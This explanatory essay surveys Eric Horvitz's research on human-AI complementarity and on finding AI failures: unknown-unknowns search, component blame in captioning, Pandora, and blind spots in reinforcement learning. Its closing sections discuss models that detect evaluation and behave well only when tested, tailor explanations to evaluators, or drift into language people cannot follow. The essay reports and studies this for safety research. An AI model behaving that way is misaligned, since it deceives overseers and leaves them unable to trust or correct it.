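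Even a perfectly rational person may not know how good an AI is at her particular task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when she can still be sure of gaining from its advice. (This is the same Wilder who worked with Horvitz and Kamar.) If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from her, a small but reliable link between its advice and the truth is enough. If they tend to err in the same direction, she can count on a gain only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to make up for the shared errors.

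Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on general forecasting questions, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried prompts that told the model to reason differently. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. That prompt raised the mean squared error of the AI's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining those forecasts with the human ones gave an error of 0.0049, against 0.0052 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. The gain is tiny, but it is consistent with the result from the cancer slides, where a model that performed worse in places worked better in combination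 with people.

The best recent evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone comes from a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues. Each of 69 participants ran a simulated business that had to order stock before knowing demand. The AI, a language model that could adjust the recommendations of a standard ordering formula, scored 0.482 on a scale of profit when it worked alone. People who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466. People who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning before making the final decision scored 0.534. They improved on the AI's recommendations most when it had misread the situation, for instance by failing to notice that an order had been lost in transit.

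In another arrangement, the AI placed the orders and participants could give it general guidance every four rounds. This scored 0.464, no better than the AI alone. In this experiment, people helped when they made each decision but not when they only gave occasional guidance, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise AI agents that way. The researchers randomised the order of the arrangements and registered their plan in advance, so the result is fairly solid for this game. It is weaker evidence about experienced managers or other kinds of work.

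Ferrario and colleagues object to using complementarity as a standard. A team that is right 62 percent of the time passes if each partner alone manages 60 percent, while a team that is right 98 percent of the time fails if the AI alone does equally well. The standard also ignores the time and effort that teamwork takes, and nobody can apply it until the right answers are known. Ferrario and colleagues would instead treat a team's past successes as one piece of evidence that its answers are reliable, along with evidence about fairness, cost and stability after updates. This is a better use of complementarity, and it accounts for the disruption that Bansal measured.

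### What is left for the person

Some evidence suggests that the person's contribution will shrink. In Wilder's study, joint training helped most when the model was small and had to make mistakes somewhere. The inventory paper's benchmark used fast, lightweight language models, and a stronger model might detect a lost order without help. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, leaving the decision to the AI will eventually be the better choice, no matter how little information the two share.

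Horvitz replied on the podcast that colleagues in China had built a system that wrote and sang a beautiful song, but he wanted songs from people who had lived through what they sang about. He expected people to keep wanting human teachers, doctors and caregivers, and to value them more as automation spread. He may well be right, but this is a different claim from complementarity, because a patient's preference for a human doctor doesn't make the doctor's diagnosis more accurate.

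A stronger reply is that the person may know things the AI can't access. A doctor notices how a patient walks into the room and what the patient avoids mentioning, and even a better model can't use those facts unless someone provides them. In Amin and colleagues' model, the share of the AI's information that the person already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves, so long as the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. People can also reduce the harm from misusing advice by learning when to discount it, and developers can reduce it by training models to work well with people, as Wilder did.

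A doctor can notice things that an AI system has no data on, but this advantage lasts only while the system's sources of information stay the same. Cameras, microphones and fuller records can give a system much of what the doctor notices, and MSR AI's situated systems were a step in that direction. As such work succeeds, people will have less information that the system lacks.

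## Research on AI systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions

People working with an AI system can catch more of its mistakes if the system indicates when it is unsure. Researchers call an error that a model makes with low confidence a known unknown, because software can flag the case and ask someone to check it. An unknown unknown is an error that the model makes with high confidence. Such errors often appear when a system is used in the open world, meaning real conditions that include situations its designers and training data did not cover.

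*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. It then confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Checking the cases where the model is unsure would not reveal the problem.

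Horvitz had raised the subject while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 2007 to 2009. His presidential address in July 2008 was on AI in the open world. In February 2009 he brought a panel of researchers to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, reported that the panel was sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively or escape human control, but that its members wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems and avoid surprises.

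Horvitz later worked on this problem at Microsoft with Ece Kamar and others. They published four studies between 2016 and 2018.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Suppose a model makes 10,000 confident predictions, of which 300 are wrong, and its owner can afford to have people check 100 of the 10,000. If the owner picks the 100 at random, the checks will find about 3 errors. Suppose also that 240 of the errors fall in one group of 600 similar cases, such as white dogs. Checking 100 cases picked at random from that group would find about 40 errors.

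The owner of an AI system doesn't know in advance which group to check. Lakkaraju, then an intern from Stanford University, and her co-authors developed a method that first sorts the confident predictions into groups and learns which groups to check. It needs only the model's answers, its confidence scores and the features of each case, so an outsider could use it on a commercial product without seeing the training data.

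An algorithm forms the groups by searching for short descriptions, such as "white and has pointed ears", that cover cases with similar features and similar confidence scores. It gives priority to descriptions that cover many cases not yet in a group. An engineer can then read the descriptions to see what kind of case the model gets wrong.

The algorithm then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. A check earns 1 point if it finds an error and nothing if it doesn't, minus up to 0.2 points for the cost of the check. After trying each group once, the algorithm repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

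average payoff so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for groups with few checks. In the invented example, the first check of the bad group has a 60 percent chance of finding no error, and without the bonus the algorithm might never check that group again. Some of the 100 checks will go to harmless groups, so the method will probably find fewer than 40 errors, but it should find many more than 3.

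The algorithm also has to account for groups running out of errors. If a group had 50 unchecked cases when a check found an error and now has 25, the algorithm gives that result half its original weight.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The method's groups concentrated the errors better than those produced by standard clustering methods. Among the pictures, one group was white chihuahuas, another brown dogs and a third white cats. The algorithm made most of its checks on these dogs, which were missing from the training data, and few on the cats. When allowed to check a fifth of the confident predictions, it did better than checking at random or checking the cases least like the training data.

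The design of these tests favoured the method. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the blind spot themselves by removing certain kinds of example from the training data, so the errors were likely to cluster. Only the Amazon test, in which they trained a model on electronics reviews and tried it on book reviews, used a naturally occurring difference. In that test, an existing algorithm for choosing among groups did slightly better than the new one. The researchers also counted any prediction above 65 percent confidence as confident, a low threshold when there are only two possible answers.

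The method assumes, as the paper states, that errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. If the 300 errors in the example were spread evenly over all the groups, the method would find about 3, the same as random checks. Even when the method works, it misses scattered errors. Outside the bad group there are 60 errors in 9,400 cases, so finding each one would take about 157 checks.

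### Finding the component at fault

Many products combine several models, so there is more than one output to check. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a Microsoft system that writes captions for photographs, which could help blind people. Its detector lists words for what is in the picture, its language model writes 500 possible captions from those words without seeing the picture, and its reranker picks the caption that fits best.

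When a caption is wrong, it is hard to tell which component to improve, and building a better version of each one would take months. Nushi, who began the work as an intern from ETH Zurich, and her co-authors instead had people imitate the improvements for 1,000 pictures. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that made no sense or read badly, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components, and asked other workers to rate the final captions.

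| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | none |
| Detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, so the experiment could have kept them from working on the wrong component. Rating the captions cost another $250, for a total of $1,850. More than half of the money for corrections was spent on the language model, where corrections helped least.

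Some corrections made the captions worse. Improving one component can harm the whole system if the others have adapted to its faults. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers fixed the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it generated a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's verbs slightly reduced the share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8 to 57.1 percent.

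The figures are upper limits on what engineers could gain, because people simulated near-perfect components. A real team might improve the reranker only a little, and the study can't show how hard that would be.

### Describing when a system fails

In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) returned to the captioning system to find out which pictures cause trouble, something the average of 57.8 percent does little to show. They used a set of tools called Pandora, which sorts pictures into clusters by subject and then builds a decision tree for each cluster. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, in this case whether people will find the caption satisfactory. Engineers can read the questions to see the conditions under which the system fails.

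People were satisfied with every caption in the vegetable cluster, 80 percent in the baseball cluster, 59 percent in the kitchen cluster and 46 percent in a cluster of pictures of men with phones, ties or hats. The trees also showed more specific faults. Kitchen captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing, apparently because people preferred a more precise word, such as "cooking". Baseball captions usually failed when the detector reported a kite.

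A single tree for all the pictures, using the objects and activities in them, predicted people's satisfaction correctly 59.7 percent of the time, barely better than the 57.8 percent from always predicting "satisfactory". Using a separate tree for each cluster raised accuracy to 75.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from grouping the pictures. Individual workers agreed with the majority of their fellow workers 84 percent of the time.

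Trees that used only the system's own signals, such as the detector's word list, were at least as accurate as those that used people's descriptions. The detector reported a cat in 20 percent of the pictures, although fewer than 4 percent contained one, so "cat" in its word list was a sign of a likely error. A captioning system could use such signals to warn a blind user without waiting for a person to look at the picture. People would still have to rate captions beforehand to train the trees.

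Pandora sorted 1,000 pictures into 30 clusters, an average of 33 each, which is very few for learning detailed rules. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) points out that Pandora also depends on the clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups. The paper proposes starting from people's reports of failures and then finding similar cases. It describes Pandora as a useful complement to this approach, because partly automated methods need less manual analysis.

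### Training an agent to ask for help

A driverless car's mistake, unlike a wrong caption, may be impossible to correct afterward. Developers often train driverless cars in simulators, where mistakes harm no one. If the simulator contains no ambulances, the car may treat a road with an ambulance as an ordinary one and keep driving with high confidence. More practice in the same simulator won't help, because the software can't distinguish the two situations.

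In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) defined a blind spot as a simulated situation that matches at least one real situation in which the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable. One unacceptable result is enough to prove a blind spot, but many acceptable results can't rule one out, because the agent may not yet have encountered the real situation in which its action is unacceptable.

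Their method collects feedback from an overseer, estimates which situations are blind spots, and trains a model to recognise similar ones. The agent asks for help when this model predicts a blind spot. The researchers tested the method on two simple video games, with a program acting as the overseer. In one, based on *Flappy Bird*, a bird must fly between pipes. The agent learned to fly high, but in the test version this was dangerous near low pipes made of copper, and the agent could not tell which pipes were copper.

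When the overseer corrected only the more serious mistakes, the agent asked for help 14 percent of the time and scored an average of −125. An agent that never asked scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. The method closed 58 percent of the gap between those two scores with about a seventh of the requests. That is an efficient use of the overseer's time, but −125 is still a bad score and would be unacceptable for a car.

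The agent's score depended heavily on the kind of feedback it received. In another version, the agent watched the overseer play, and the overseer then marked any harmless differences between their choices as acceptable. The agent scored −373, worse than if it had never asked for help. A good player flies low well before reaching a copper pipe, so the demonstrations never showed the agent what happens when a bird arrives too high. Corrections gave better information because they came from the agent's own mistakes, but collecting them poses a safety problem, since someone has to let the agent act in the real world and stop it in time.

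This method also needs clues the software can observe. A car whose software has no category for ambulances might still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour. If dangerous situations had no visible features in common, the car would have no basis for deciding when to ask.

### Language models and agents

All four studies tested narrow systems. The first method, for example, needs a fixed set of answers and a confidence score for each. A chatbot's reply may contain ten statements, nine of them right, and it is unclear what a confidence score for the whole reply would mean. Pandora needs components whose output people can read, and its inventors left single large models for future work.

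Some of the ideas should carry over better to agents. When several language models share a task, they usually pass written messages, and a person can correct a message and rerun the rest of the task, as workers did with the detector's word lists. But while a worker can judge a caption in seconds, an expert may need days to judge a large piece of software that an agent has written, so 1,000 checks would cost far more than $1,850.

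Evidence suggests that chatbot failures also form patterns. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations between people and chatbots. In 79 percent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. These invisible failures fell into eight types. The researchers then replaced the original replies, from about 2024, with replies from three current models. Failures became much less common, but most were still of the invisible kind, and the mix of types seemed stable.

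Unremarked failures differ slightly from unknown unknowns because they depend on the user's reaction rather than the model's confidence. The original users also never saw the replacement replies, so their reactions to them are unknown. Still, the findings support two ideas behind Horvitz's research: that failures cluster enough to be worth sorting, and that a company that waits for complaints will miss most of them. Microsoft continues to look for failures. In October 2026, Microsoft Research's *What AI gets wrong and what failure teaches us* (2026) featured Jennifer Neville's work on "surprising failures" that make it hard for AI to handle complexity.

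### Reliability and the safety of more capable AI

Horvitz thought this research also mattered for systems far more capable than those he studied. In a 2015 article, he and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wrote that researchers should investigate any way people might lose control of AI, even if the risk seemed small and distant. But they thought it was more important to work on near-term problems, such as software errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow instructions too literally.

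Research on the faults of current AI systems overlaps with research on the dangers of future ones. A system that takes an instruction too literally is usually a nuisance today, but it could do great harm if it controlled a power grid. A method that finds this fault in current systems may later prevent such harm. Researchers can also test the method on current systems and count the errors it finds, which they can't do with systems that nobody has built.

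Horvitz also considered AI systems that did not yet exist. In February 2017, a few months before he took charge of the labs, he helped organise a workshop on adverse AI outcomes at Arizona State University. About 40 people took part. Some worked out how AI could cause a disaster, for instance through automated cyberattacks or the manipulation of financial markets, and others tried to devise defences. Participants had to turn vague fears into a sequence of events that someone could interrupt. The workshop could cover only the disasters they could imagine, which is a serious limitation for research on unknown unknowns.

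The main objection to Horvitz's argument is that more capable systems may fail in different ways. The captioning system failed because it had learned the wrong patterns, and it made the same mistakes whether or not anyone was checking. A more capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. A hundred checks would then find nothing, however well an algorithm chose them. The four methods also rely on a person, or a program standing in for one, who knows the right answer, and there may be no such person if a system's work is beyond the best experts.

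Testers can hide the test by checking a sample of the system's real work afterward, and the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues could help choose the sample. Sampling works less well against rare disasters, which may not appear in any sample until it is too late, and it doesn't solve the problem of judging work that no one understands. Research on reliability is therefore necessary for the safety of very capable AI but probably not sufficient.

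Horvitz's own concerns have moved in this direction. He and three co-authors wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) that the coming decades might be a turning point comparable to the industrial revolution. Two months later, he observed in *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) that the abilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them.

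He developed this point in the journal *Science* in June 2026 with Robert West, a researcher at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they warned that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding. AI agents that communicate with each other may drift away from language that people can follow. Systems that someone uses for a long time can learn about that person's fears and need to belong, so AI may come to understand people better while people understand AI less.

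In the studies of 2016 to 2018, a person could see what the software had missed, but Horvitz and West worried about blind spots in the people doing the checking. They also raised the main objection to the earlier methods, warning that models increasingly aware of being evaluated might give the answers their evaluators expect. They recommended adding tests that resemble real use, encouraging agents to communicate in ways people can understand, and having AI systems that help build other systems produce explanations for people to examine.

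The last proposal is the weakest, because a model that tailors its answers to an evaluator could tailor its explanations too. People would need to check those explanations against the system's behavior. Horvitz and West argued that even partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk early enough to correct it, which is also the best argument for the earlier methods. Their subtlest worry, reported by TechRadar, was that people might "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Better tools for finding errors would do little to help if people no longer wanted to use them.
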